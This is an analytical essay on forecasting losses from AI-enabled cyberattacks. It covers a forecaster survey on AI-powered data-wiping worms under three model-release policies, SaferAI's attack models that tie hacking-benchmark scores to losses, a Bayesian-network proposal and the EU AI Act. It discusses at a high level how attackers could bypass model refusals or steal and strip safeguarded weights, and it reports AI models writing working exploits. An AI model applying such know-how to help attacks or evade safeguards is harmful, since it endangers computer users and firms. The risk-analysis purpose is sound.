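The attack counts from autumn 2026 can't show what other rules would have done, but researchers can ask forecasters to estimate this. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked how likely a very costly worm would be if developers released AI models with a dangerous hacking ability under each of three release policies.

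A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each machine. Halstead and Righetti, who work at GovAI, considered only data-damaging worms, which wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many computers. They left out espionage, damage to physical equipment, and worms that only recruit machines to send spam. Their results concern the tail event in the loss identity and have little bearing on fraud or ordinary ransomware.

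### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had stolen from the NSA. North Korea used them in the WannaCry worm a month later, and Russia used them in NotPetya in June. WannaCry encrypted files on about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. The damage then slowed sharply because a security researcher had registered a web address that the worm checked before encrypting anything. NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through their accounting software and destroyed their data. Russia apparently meant to limit the damage to Ukraine, but the worm reached firms such as the shipping company Maersk through their Ukrainian offices.

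Halstead and Righetti put the cost of NotPetya at about $10 billion. They rely mainly on a 2023 academic study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added $1.8 billion of losses reported by eight large companies to $7.3 billion of lost profit among those companies' customers. That total is too low because it leaves out Ukrainian companies and all governments, but also too high because competitors picked up some of the lost sales. A different method starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its yearly output, and gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti trust this estimate less because nobody can verify the claim.

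They estimate that WannaCry cost between $1 billion and $4 billion, well below the $10 billion high-end estimate quoted in GovAI's review of global losses. The top of their range assumes that each infected computer cost about $17,000, as in NotPetya. They extrapolated the bottom from £6 million of costs in English hospitals, using assumptions in which they have little confidence.

Both worms could have been much worse. WannaCry's infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours, and at that pace another ten hours would have brought the total to 78 million computers. At the worm's estimated cost per machine, the damage would have been $674 billion. Halstead and Righetti think this figure is too high because companies would have disconnected their networks, and a firm that has already stopped work loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. The insurance market Lloyd's modelled similar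 worms in 2019 and estimated damage of $85 billion to $193 billion.

They conclude that a worst-case version of either worm could have cost around $100 billion in 2017. They suggest $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm released today, and think the upper end would now be harder to reach because security software has improved.

### The hardest step in making a worm

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to take control of a computer. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run programs remotely, gives administrator-level control or higher, and works on more than 10 million systems.

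Elite exploits are scarce and expensive. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on the most important one in the 2017 leak, and brokers now pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify Google's records of previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited. They found about one elite exploit a year from 2020 to 2024 and five in 2025, and they attributed none to hobbyists or ordinary lone professionals. Nobody outside the project has checked the classification.

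The 2017 leak was close to a natural experiment. The only two major worms since 2009 appeared within eleven weeks of it, which suggests that attackers had been short of exploits. Alternatively, Russia may already have had comparable exploits but not wanted to waste them on a worm. An attacker lost very little by using the leaked ones once they were public and a fix was available.

But the leak made the same tools available to hobbyists everywhere, and none produced a comparably damaging worm before most users had installed the fix. Even North Korea's worm was full of errors. Building the rest of a worm must be fairly hard too, so a model that wrote exploits but gave little help with the other parts would add less risk.

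An attacker might also succeed without an elite exploit by combining several weaker ones or letting the worm rewrite itself as it spreads. Scientific American describes an AI-powered prototype, built by researchers in an isolated virtual environment, that can learn, whereas older worms could only follow their designers' instructions. Halstead and Righetti exclude worms that change their own code after release, so AI could make worms more dangerous before AI reaches the ability they studied.

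The survey asked forecasters to suppose a result called Elite Exploit Uplift, in which a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to frontier models enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. Respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers. If the 25% applied to all of them, 2,500 to 25,000 people could develop such exploits, work that took the NSA's analysts nearly a year.

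### Who answered, and what they forecast

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700 each. In July and August 2025, they received answers from 8 cybersecurity experts, two of whom completed only a short version, and from 13 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In a second round in December 2025 and January 2026, they asked 13 superforecasters and only 4 experts how capable and how willing different kinds of attackers were. All the forecasts about damage and release policies come from the summer round.

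The researchers surveyed experts they could easily reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the report. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out the researchers' own estimates, and they could not discuss their answers with each other. With eight experts at most, one changed answer could move the median noticeably.

| Median forecast for 2026 | Experts, no further AI progress | Experts, with uplift | Superforecasters, no further AI progress | Superforecasters, with uplift |
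|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | about $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

(The 12% and 5% come from dividing the uplift forecasts by the reported increases of 3.5 and 3 times.)

The experts' 41% assumes that AI has passed the test and that developers publish such models with open weights and no safeguards. When the respondents answered, they thought the test result was years away, so the 41% is not a forecast for 2026.

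Like other conditional forecasts, the 3.5-fold increase reflects both the condition's direct effects and what else would probably be true if the condition were met. Some respondents reasoned that if lone hackers could write elite exploits, states and criminal gangs had probably gained new abilities too. The policy questions better isolate the effect of the release rule, because they hold the uplift fixed and change only the rule.

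### Why the damage forecasts look too high

Halstead and Righetti find the survey's baseline damage of $10 billion to $15 billion a year implausible. Two worms since 2009 together caused perhaps $11 billion of damage, or somewhat under $1 billion a year. The survey's probabilities look more reasonable. Only NotPetya reached $10 billion, which is a rate of about 6% a year. That is close to the superforecasters' 5% and half the experts' 12%.

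Enormous disasters add far more to average damage than smaller worms do, so smaller worms can't explain the difference. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the year's damage would fall between $100 million and $1 billion, which adds at most $0.2 billion to the average. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If we value that outcome at $5 trillion, it adds $5 billion, half of the superforecasters' average. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but using 0.01% instead would lower expected damage by $4.5 billion a year.

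The historical record is still consistent with an average well above $1 billion. If a $100 billion worm had a 5% chance of appearing each year, it would add $5 billion to expected yearly damage, and the chance of seeing none in 16 years would be 44%. Worms of that size would need a 15% yearly chance to produce the experts' $15 billion, and the chance of seeing none in 16 years would then be only 7%. Halstead and Righetti seem right to distrust the survey's baseline, but a baseline of a few billion dollars is defensible.

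Their own risk model doesn't ask anyone to guess total damage. It divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that members can build such a worm by the chance that at least one would be willing to release it. If p₁ to p₅ are the results for the five classes, then:

**Expected damage from the first worm = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × cost of the worm**

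The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. In this model, uplift adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The direct forecasts in the table imply much larger increases, of $52 billion for experts and $23 billion for superforecasters. The gap is partly because the model counts only the first worm of the year. Halstead and Righetti exclude later worms because a first attack might scare companies into improving their security or inspire imitators.

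Most of the gap seems to come from different beliefs about how much damage one worm could do. Halstead and Righetti also combined the survey's baseline probabilities with a cost of $10 billion to $100 billion per worm, which gave expected damage of $2.4 billion a year for experts and about $1 billion for superforecasters. Multiplying these figures by 3.5 for experts and 3 for superforecasters gives increases of about $6 billion and $2 billion, both within the model's range. The model's estimate of how much likelier a worm becomes is therefore roughly in line with the forecasters' estimates. The range of $1 billion to $10 billion is the better starting point for a forecast of losses.

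### Disagreement about who would attack

Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about which attackers to worry about. The table below shows the rough yearly chance that each class of attacker could build a worm and would release it, assuming no further AI progress. These figures come from multiplying each group's median answers from the winter round.

| Attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
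|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hackers, hobbyist or professional | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 0.1% | about 0% | 11% |
| State team of 100, such as North Korea's | 1% | 8% | 12% |
| State team of 1,000, such as Russia's | 3% | 32% | 5% |
| At least one of these | 4% | 38% | 26% |

The experts' answers put most of the risk on the leading cyber powers, while the superforecasters' answers put most of it on criminal teams and second-rank states. (Multiplying medians is a shortcut, and with four experts the second column is very fragile.)

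Without AI uplift, lone hackers add nothing to expected damage because they can't write elite exploits. Almost all respondents thought that at least one of them would release a worm if they could. If uplift gave lone professionals a 25% chance of writing the exploit, they would still have to complete the other steps, which Halstead and Righetti give them an 8% chance of doing. They put the chance that at least one is willing at 85%. Multiplying the three gives a 1.7% chance of a worm each year, or about $0.9 billion of expected damage if the worm causes $50 billion in damage. If AI also raised the 8% to 50%, the chance would be 10.6% and the expected damage $5.3 billion.

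Both results may be too low, because the model treats each class as if all its members succeed or fail together. If 2,500 people could write elite exploits and 8% of them could finish a worm, 200 people could launch one. The chance that at least one of them is willing could be well above 1.7%. Halstead and Righetti concede that making the number of attackers a separate variable might have been better.

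### The three release policies

| Policy | What the public gets | What defenders get | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Published weights and no safeguards | The same | None |
| Safeguarded release | Access through the developer's servers to a model trained to refuse requests for flaws and exploits | The same restricted model | None |
| Head start | The safeguarded version | Seven vetted organisations get a version without refusals | The developer publishes the weights after four months |

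The seven organisations in the head start are Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups whose vetted hackers earn rewards for finding flaws.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected safeguarded release and the head start to make a $10 billion worm less likely than open release would. Answers varied widely, and some respondents expected only a small reduction. Halstead and Righetti found no clear consensus on which policy would work best. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that both restrictions reduce the risk, but needs a separate assumption, with a wide range, for the size of the reduction.

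Respondents generally thought that safeguarded release would do most to stop lone hackers. Better-equipped attackers could get past the refusals or steal the weights, and the policy as described protects the weights only against moderate efforts by individual hackers. Many respondents worried that a thief would strip out the safeguards and sell exploits as a service. A single theft by a capable group could then give thousands of lone hackers the help that the safeguards had denied them. Developers can watch for suspicious use on their own servers, but respondents pointed out that a criminal looking for flaws resembles a security researcher doing the same work.

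Some of the disagreement about policy probably comes from disagreement about which attackers account for the added risk. Suppose safeguards prevent 70% of worms by lone hackers and 10% of worms by states. The safeguards would remove 58% of the added risk if lone hackers account for 80% of it and states for the rest, but only 22% if those shares are reversed. Two forecasters who agree about how well safeguards work could therefore still give very different answers.

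Several respondents doubted that a four-month head start would be enough for defenders, who have a lot of software to protect and may find more flaws than they can quickly fix. Others argued that publishing the weights afterwards cancels much of the benefit, since attackers can keep using the model for years.

Asking about a single calendar year can also make the head start look more effective than it is. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January, and attackers need three months with it to write an exploit. Under open release, they are ready on 1 April and have nine months left in the year to attack. Under the head start, they get the model on 1 May, are ready on 1 August and have five months left. The time at risk that year falls by 44% even if defenders repair nothing. In the following year, the risk would be the same under both policies. A question covering two or three years would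 distinguish a real reduction in risk from a delay.

### What developers have done since the survey

The survey ended before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and its forecasts of when uplift would arrive are now out of date. In the summary of Halstead and Righetti's report, the median expert's date is 2031 and the median superforecaster's is 2029, while the body gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative.

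Their reason is a jump in the ability to write exploits. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. On the same flaws, Mythos produced 181 working exploits. In another test, Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the fix's release.

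These results come from the developer and have not been independently verified. Expert teams with very large computing budgets produced them, whereas the survey's condition concerns moderately skilled individuals. None of the exploits had all four elite properties. One came close, but it worked on an operating system that runs only a small fraction of the world's servers. Halstead and Righetti don't think Elite Exploit Uplift has happened, because nobody has released a Mythos-level model to the public without strong safeguards. They find it hard to rule out that such a release would meet the condition.

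Anthropic released Mythos to vetted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than to the public. Halstead and Righetti put the initial number of organisations at roughly 150, while CSIS put it at about 50, perhaps because they counted at different dates. Both numbers are far larger than the seven organisations that get a head start in the survey. Anthropic later publicly released Fable, a version of Mythos with strong cyber safeguards.

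Anthropic combined early access for defenders with a safeguarded public release, a combination the survey didn't test. This avoids the respondents' main objection to the head start, because Anthropic has set no date for publishing the weights. It should therefore reduce the risk of a worm more than the survey's head start would, unless one of the vetted organisations loses control of the model. The objection that most defenders are left out still applies, although a repair to Windows or Firefox protects every user who installs it. Companies that run custom software gain much less from someone else's access.

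Fable then became unavailable to all users after a US export-control directive in June 2026. This suspension went further than any policy in the survey. It denied Fable to criminals who might have bypassed its refusals, but also to everybody who used it to write or repair software. If 5% of AI-driven losses came through Fable and half of those shifted to other models (both numbers are invented), the suspension avoided 2.5% of AI-driven losses while it lasted.

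The suspension also makes a voluntary regime harder to define, because export controls are a power separate from the June order. A forecaster who assumes voluntary rules for 2027 should include an explicit probability that the government uses such older powers again.

### How long a restriction can help

A developer can restrict only its own models. Someone else eventually publishes an open-weight model with similar abilities, after a delay called the open-weight lag. Suppose all the leading American developers adopt safeguarded release and never publish their weights. If an equivalent open-weight model appears a year later, attackers can switch to it, and the permanent restriction has delayed them by only a year. The respondents' complaint about eventual open release then applies to safeguarded release too, but at a later date.

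Whether a year is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can repair their systems. Halstead and Righetti think that for widely used software, 90% of users install a fix within two weeks to three months. They expect AI to increase the risk of worms during roughly the first three months after a release, because it helps people find flaws much faster but speeds up the installation of fixes much less. A larger benefit to defenders would come after 6 to 12 months, as software makers replace old products with new ones that AI has checked before release. Four months is therefore long enough to find some flaws and install the fixes but too short to replace much old software, while a year could be long enough for both.

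Who has the model before its open release also matters. Suppose open release would add $6 billion of expected worm damage, spread evenly over the 12 months that defenders need to catch up. If vetted defenders have the full model from the start, they can use the delay to catch up before attackers get it. If nobody outside the developer has it, those 12 months begin only when the open-weight model is released.

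| Open-weight lag | Damage if defenders have the full model from the start | Damage if nobody has it until the lag ends |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $4 billion | $6 billion, 4 months later |
| 6 months | $3 billion | $6 billion, 6 months later |
| 12 months | none | $6 billion, 12 months later |

The figures in the right-hand column are slightly too pessimistic, because a safeguarded model can still help programmers write better code. The zero in the middle column is too optimistic, because some organisations never update their systems. But on these assumptions, nearly all the benefit of a restriction comes from what defenders do while it lasts. A law that kept dangerous models from both criminals and defenders would appear to work for a year and then lose most of its effect.

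The relevant lag is in writing exploits, which may differ from the lag on general tests of knowledge or programming. Theft of weights could reduce the lag to almost nothing. A ban on publishing dangerous weights might lengthen it, but mainly if the countries with the best open-weight developers took part. A forecaster who is unsure whether the lag is 4 months or 12 should run both cases. In the example above, the two cases differ by $4 billion when defenders have access from the start.

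Defenders also have to install fixes once they exist. Microsoft published its fix for the flaws behind WannaCry on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers released the exploit and almost two months before the worm. The worm's victims could have installed the fix but hadn't. Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. If they can now turn a new fix into an exploit within hours, as Anthropic's tests of Mythos suggest, slow installation becomes more dangerous.

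## Nine attack models that turn test scores into losses

The worm survey started from a hypothetical finding about how many hackers could write powerful exploits with AI. A regulator deciding whether a developer may release a model is more likely to have a test score, such as the share of hacking puzzles the model solved. To set a sensible limit on that score, the regulator needs some idea of how much damage it implies.

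In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI modelled nine kinds of attack and estimated the losses from each if attackers had AI with a given score on one of two tests. They followed the six steps of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*: choose the attacks, break each one into parts, estimate the parts for attackers without AI, pick relevant tests, re-estimate the parts for attackers whose AI has a given test score, and combine the estimates. The aim is to support claims such as "if a model scores above this level, we can be 90% confident that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion". American aviation rules already set a limit of this kind, requiring that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

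Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for working out which part of an attack a rule would affect, and which estimates most need better evidence.

### The nine attacks

The attackers range from amateurs to the best state hacking units, on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation. The last column gives the change in estimated loss if attackers had the best AI of October 2025.

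| Attackers | Attack | Target | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing, then altering an invoice | Small firms, regional banks | Largest rise |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Clinics, law firms, schools | Rise |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing passwords to sell | Small and medium firms | Rise |
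| Team of about ten with up to $1 million | Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, telecoms, shops | Rise |
| Team of about ten with about $1 million | Ransomware | Firms with 75 to 250 employees | Rise |
| Team of about ten with about $1 million | Ransomware | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Fall |
| Leading state institution | Causing a power cut | Regional electricity company | Rise |
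| Leading state institution | Causing a power cut | Electricity company in several states | Rise |
| Top state unit | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | Maker of missiles and aircraft | Fall |

Murray and colleagues picked attacks that had been common, were realistic and seemed likely to benefit from AI. They left out attacks that AI was unlikely to help, so the rises in seven of the nine models are weak evidence of what share of all cybercrime AI increases. The list also omits worms and romance scams, so a forecaster needs other estimates for those.

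Adding the nine losses together could count some damage twice. Much of the harm from selling stolen passwords occurs when a buyer uses them in a ransomware attack. The password model includes that harm, and a separate model of the buyers might include it again.

### From the stages of an attack to a yearly loss

The security organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network, running malicious code and moving to other machines. Each SaferAI model uses only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack. An expert estimates the chance that each tactic succeeds, assuming the previous one did. Multiplying these chances gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

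In the ransomware attack on smaller firms, a gang exploits a flaw in a company's public web application, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands payment. The gang hopes for an average ransom of about $100,000. Suppose the attack has five stages, and the gang's chances of getting through them are 50%, 60%, 50%, 60% and 55%. It then succeeds in about 5% of its attempts. If AI raises each chance by 15% (from 50% to 57.5%, for example), the gang succeeds about 10% of the time, which doubles the number of successful attacks.

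The next table combines that result with the other three factors. All its numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 40 | 44 | 1.1 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Harm per success | $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 |
| Yearly loss | $50 million | $198 million | 3.96 |

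For the column without AI, Murray and colleagues drew on police and government reports, security companies, press coverage and past cases. Data on failed attacks are especially scarce because criminals don't publicize their failures and victims may never notice them. One outside expert checked each model. Most of the figures cover roughly the previous two or three years, when few attackers used AI seriously. A forecaster who starts from losses in 2025 or 2026 instead needs to subtract whatever AI had already added first, or the models will count it twice.

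Treating every stage as either a success or a failure is also a big simplification. A gang that encrypts half of a company's files before someone stops the attack has partly succeeded, and the company's loss may be much smaller than the average.

### Two tests of hacking ability

Cybench has 40 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, in areas such as cryptography and web security. It measures a puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench tests whether a model can find, exploit or repair 40 real flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. Murray and colleagues did not use most other tests because those tests relied on multiple-choice questions or had an AI mark the answers.

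The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each test. For each task, an expert assumed that attackers had an AI able to solve it and everything easier, then estimated each factor again. BountyBench has no good measure of difficulty, so the researchers combined four rankings made by a language model and had a human expert check part of the result. Real models don't always solve tasks in order of difficulty, so matching a model to a single task is somewhat arbitrary.

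The tests are also a poor match for some of the attacks. Neither test measures how well a model writes a persuasive email, yet the amateur phishing scenario had the largest rise in estimated loss. That estimate depends on a general impression of what an AI with a certain hacking score could probably write. A rule that used Cybench to decide whether a model was safe from phishing would rely on a test that doesn't measure persuasive writing.

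Solving a hacking puzzle in a test environment is easier than attacking a company whose staff may notice. Murray and colleagues would prefer controlled experiments that compare attackers with and without AI. But such experiments are expensive and can only test existing models, and nobody can run a realistic one with a top state spying unit.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware against smaller firms, because that model alone required 50 estimates from each person. For each estimate, they separately gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their numbers, a procedure known as a modified Delphi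 study.

A computer program combined the experts' answers by taking many random samples. For each sample, it picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values to get a yearly loss. The samples together gave a spread of possible losses. Because each sample used only one expert's ranges, an expert who was pessimistic about every factor could produce some very large losses.

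For the other eight attacks, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts also made estimates for the ransomware model, so those can be compared with the human experts' estimates.

The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the harm from each attack, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total loss could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

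The gap can get so wide because the estimates are multiplied together. If one group's estimates are 50% lower for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm, its total is an eighth of the other's. If they are 70% lower for all three, it is about a thirty-seventh. If a law set the limit at $1 billion of added damage, the same test score could put a model well above the limit by one group's estimates and well below it by the other's.

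No recorded outcomes show which group was closer. If the humans were, the eight simulated studies probably underestimate the damage. But both groups' estimates have flaws. One human expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer for every task, however hard. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told that it could solve the easier ones too.

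The human experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Someone whose guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of the experts' ranges and their distance from the group, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts who disagreed with the rest were still very sure of their guesses.

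A few very large estimates can determine the average. If four experts expected losses of $100 million and a fifth expected $2 billion, the average would be $480 million. For the human experts, the average loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated losses. A forecast should therefore report the spread along with the average. The researchers concede that asking about averages is a poor way to capture rare disasters, and suggest modelling those separately.

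### What drives the increase

No single factor accounts for most of the increase across the nine attacks. Murray and colleagues compared the factors by taking logarithms, which turn a product into a sum:

**A factor's share of the increase = the logarithm of its multiplier ÷ the sum of the logarithms of all the multipliers**

If a factor falls, the sum uses the absolute value of its logarithm. In the invented ransomware example, the chance of success has a share of 50%, the number of gangs 29%, harm 13% and attempts 7%.

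A rule that reverses one factor's increase can prevent a larger fraction of the added losses than that factor's share. The increases multiply each other, so undoing one also removes part of the damage that the others had caused. For example, if a rule brought the chance of success back from 10% to 5%, the yearly loss would fall by $99 million. That is 67% of the $148 million that AI added, while the factor's share is 50%.

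The main factor differs from one attack to another:

- The number of attacks rose most for amateur phishing and for data theft with bought passwords. In the data-theft model, AI did not make each attack more likely to succeed, presumably because an attacker who already has a password needs less technical help.
- Ransomware gangs became more numerous and more successful against smaller firms. There was little growth in the number of attackers going after large firms, and only a modest rise in their successes.
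- For attacks on the larger electricity company, the simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 could not help much with advanced exploits. They expected a model that solved every test task to overcome that obstacle.

The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would attract the police, and that attackers would lack the equipment to run them. That reasoning now looks doubtful for simple attacks on websites, because one hacker's AI agents tried to enter more than 1,200 sites in the autumn 2026 campaign. A forecaster who updates the models should probably start with the number of attempts.

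The two falls in the first table may come in large part from the way the models calculate averages. The simulated experts' explanation, that AI could mislead skilled attackers and get in their way, is also possible. For a quantity with lowest value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest value *b*, the average is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6. Suppose the harm without AI is most likely $1 million but could be anything from zero to $20 million. The average is $4 million. If a simulated expert then says that AI raises the most likely harm to $1.2 million, with a range from $0.5 million to $3 million, the average drops to about $1.4 million. The expert thinks AI makes the typical attack worse, but the model shows a fall of 65% because the range has narrowed. Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts often narrowed the ranges like this, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the models that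 AI protects large companies or arms manufacturers.

### Old scores and missing defenders

Scores on both tests rose quickly. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 55% and 60% later that year. On BountyBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5%, and the best system in the SaferAI study reached 12.5%.

These scores are too old for a forecast made in late 2026. By then Anthropic had reported that Mythos could turn flaws in Firefox into dozens of working exploits, which is close to what the exploitation tasks in BountyBench measure. For attackers with access to such a model, the setting in which AI solves every task is a better starting point than the setting for October 2025. A forecaster should still look up each model's score and check that its developer didn't train it on published solutions.

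Once AIs can solve every task in a test, their scores no longer show which is more capable. The SaferAI models would then predict the same loss for an AI that barely finished the last task and for one that could do far more. An evaluation rule tied to a particular test would have the same problem, and would need a harder test every year or two, along with new estimates of what its scores mean.

The models hold defences constant because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of the AI. Both assumptions make the added loss too high for a forecast, while the cautious simulated experts and the omission of disasters make it too low. Nobody knows which errors are larger. The nine models are best for comparing one kind of attack with another, but even those comparisons are weak where a fall may come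 from narrower ranges.

A phishing experiment suggests how much defence could matter. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Heiding and colleagues that 54% of people clicked on links in emails from an automated AI system, against 12% for ordinary phishing. Heiding and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of phishing emails without flagging any genuine ones. If that filter worked equally well in practice, 1,000 AI-written emails would produce about 15 clicks (1,000 × 2.75% × 54%), compared with 540 without the filter and 120 from 1,000 unfiltered ordinary phishing emails. The real number would probably be higher than 15, since criminals would rewrite their emails until they got past the filter. But a forecast that includes only the jump from 12% to 54% could predict a rise in clicks when they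 would actually fall.

### Updating the estimates as evidence arrives

Jackson and colleagues, at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, propose modeling attackers and defenders together in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. In their phishing example, the points include how well AI writes, how convincing the email is, who the attacker is, how often filters catch the email, and how fast defenders adapt. The final point is the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. The example is an illustration and includes no estimate of losses.

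The SaferAI models are Bayesian networks too, but they mainly calculate forwards, from a test score to a loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified version can't answer every question about how the parts depend on each other. Jackson and colleagues also want to reason backwards from an observed change to its likely causes.

The rise in incidents that the broker Marsh reported in autumn 2026 is the kind of evidence such a network could use. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 30% chance that AI had raised ransomware losses from $50 million to $198 million, as in the example above, and a 70% chance that it had done nothing. The expected loss was then about $94 million. Incidents now double. If the forecaster thinks this had an 80% chance of happening with AI's help and a 20% chance without it, the probability that AI is responsible becomes:

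**(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%**

The expected loss rises to about $143 million. But if other causes, such as a change in Marsh's clients, gave incidents a 40% chance of doubling anyway, the probability would be only 46%. The result depends heavily on that chance, which nobody has measured but which the forecaster has to state explicitly to use the network.

Developers' own danger levels would be hard to put into such a network. Jackson and colleagues found that most use words such as "meaningful" or "significant" without a number. The AI company Magic is an exception. Its threshold includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a threshold of doubled productivity on important hacking tasks, but a later version dropped it.

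A full network would take a lot of work to build and maintain. Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, and they warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. They suggest checking whether a network could have predicted new incidents from the information available beforehand. The SaferAI models should be tested the same way. If one of them predicts a tenfold rise in a particular attack but insurance claims for that attack stay flat, the model needs revision.

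### Where a rule would enter

Murray and colleagues assume full access to a model's abilities, but suggest that later versions could multiply by the chance that an attacker gets it. The multiplication should apply only to the loss that AI adds, because criminals who lose access to a model can go back to their older methods:

**Loss under a rule = loss without AI + chance of access × loss added by AI**

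If a rule avoids 18% of AI-driven losses, as in the earlier example, we can treat that as an 82% chance of access. The ransomware loss would then be $50 million + 0.82 × $148 million, or about $171 million.

A single probability of access may be too crude when a rule affects only one factor. The next table applies three rules to the ransomware example, assuming that each rule works perfectly and that attackers don't switch to other models.

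| Rule | Change in the SaferAI model | Point in the Berkeley network | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | None | $198 million |
| Account checks that keep out new criminals | 100 gangs instead of 150 | Who the attacker is | $132 million |
| Refusal to write code for the first break-in | Chance at the first stage returns to 50% | How convincing the email is, if the model also refuses to write phishing | $172 million |
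| Fast reporting that limits the damage | Harm returns to $250,000 | None yet, because the network ends with an opened email | $165 million |

The refusal saves the least because AI still helps at the other four stages. If AI had helped only with the first break-in, the same refusal would have removed the entire increase in the chance of success. A separate test score for each stage would therefore be more useful to a regulator than one overall score.

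Together, the three rules would cut the loss by $102 million, to about $96 million. Adding up their separate savings gives $125 million, which is too high because one rule can't reduce the loss from an attack that another has already prevented. Similarly, if the forecaster has already lowered the chance of access to reflect account checks, they shouldn't also lower the number of gangs for the same checks.

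Early access for defenders could push losses below the original $50 million, because a repaired flaw also stops criminals who don't use AI. In these models, no limit on attackers' access to AI can reduce losses below that level.

Account checks hinder amateurs far more than states, so a forecaster should choose a separate chance of access for each kind of attacker.

A forecaster using a Bayesian network must also set the rule by hand instead of entering it as evidence, to avoid the error in the earlier example of the dangerous and calm worlds.

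## Mandatory evaluation, audit and incident reporting

A developer can learn from a test that its model is very good at hacking and still release it unchanged. Laws on testing differ mainly in what happens after such a result. The European Union's AI Act lets officials take a dangerous model off the market. No American state law gives officials this power, and as of December 2026 Congress had not passed any of the federal proposals that would.

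### The European Union's AI Act

The Act puts its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act applies to any company that offers the model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies, and publishing the weights doesn't exempt a systemic-risk model. Providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to the certification firm Nemko Digital.

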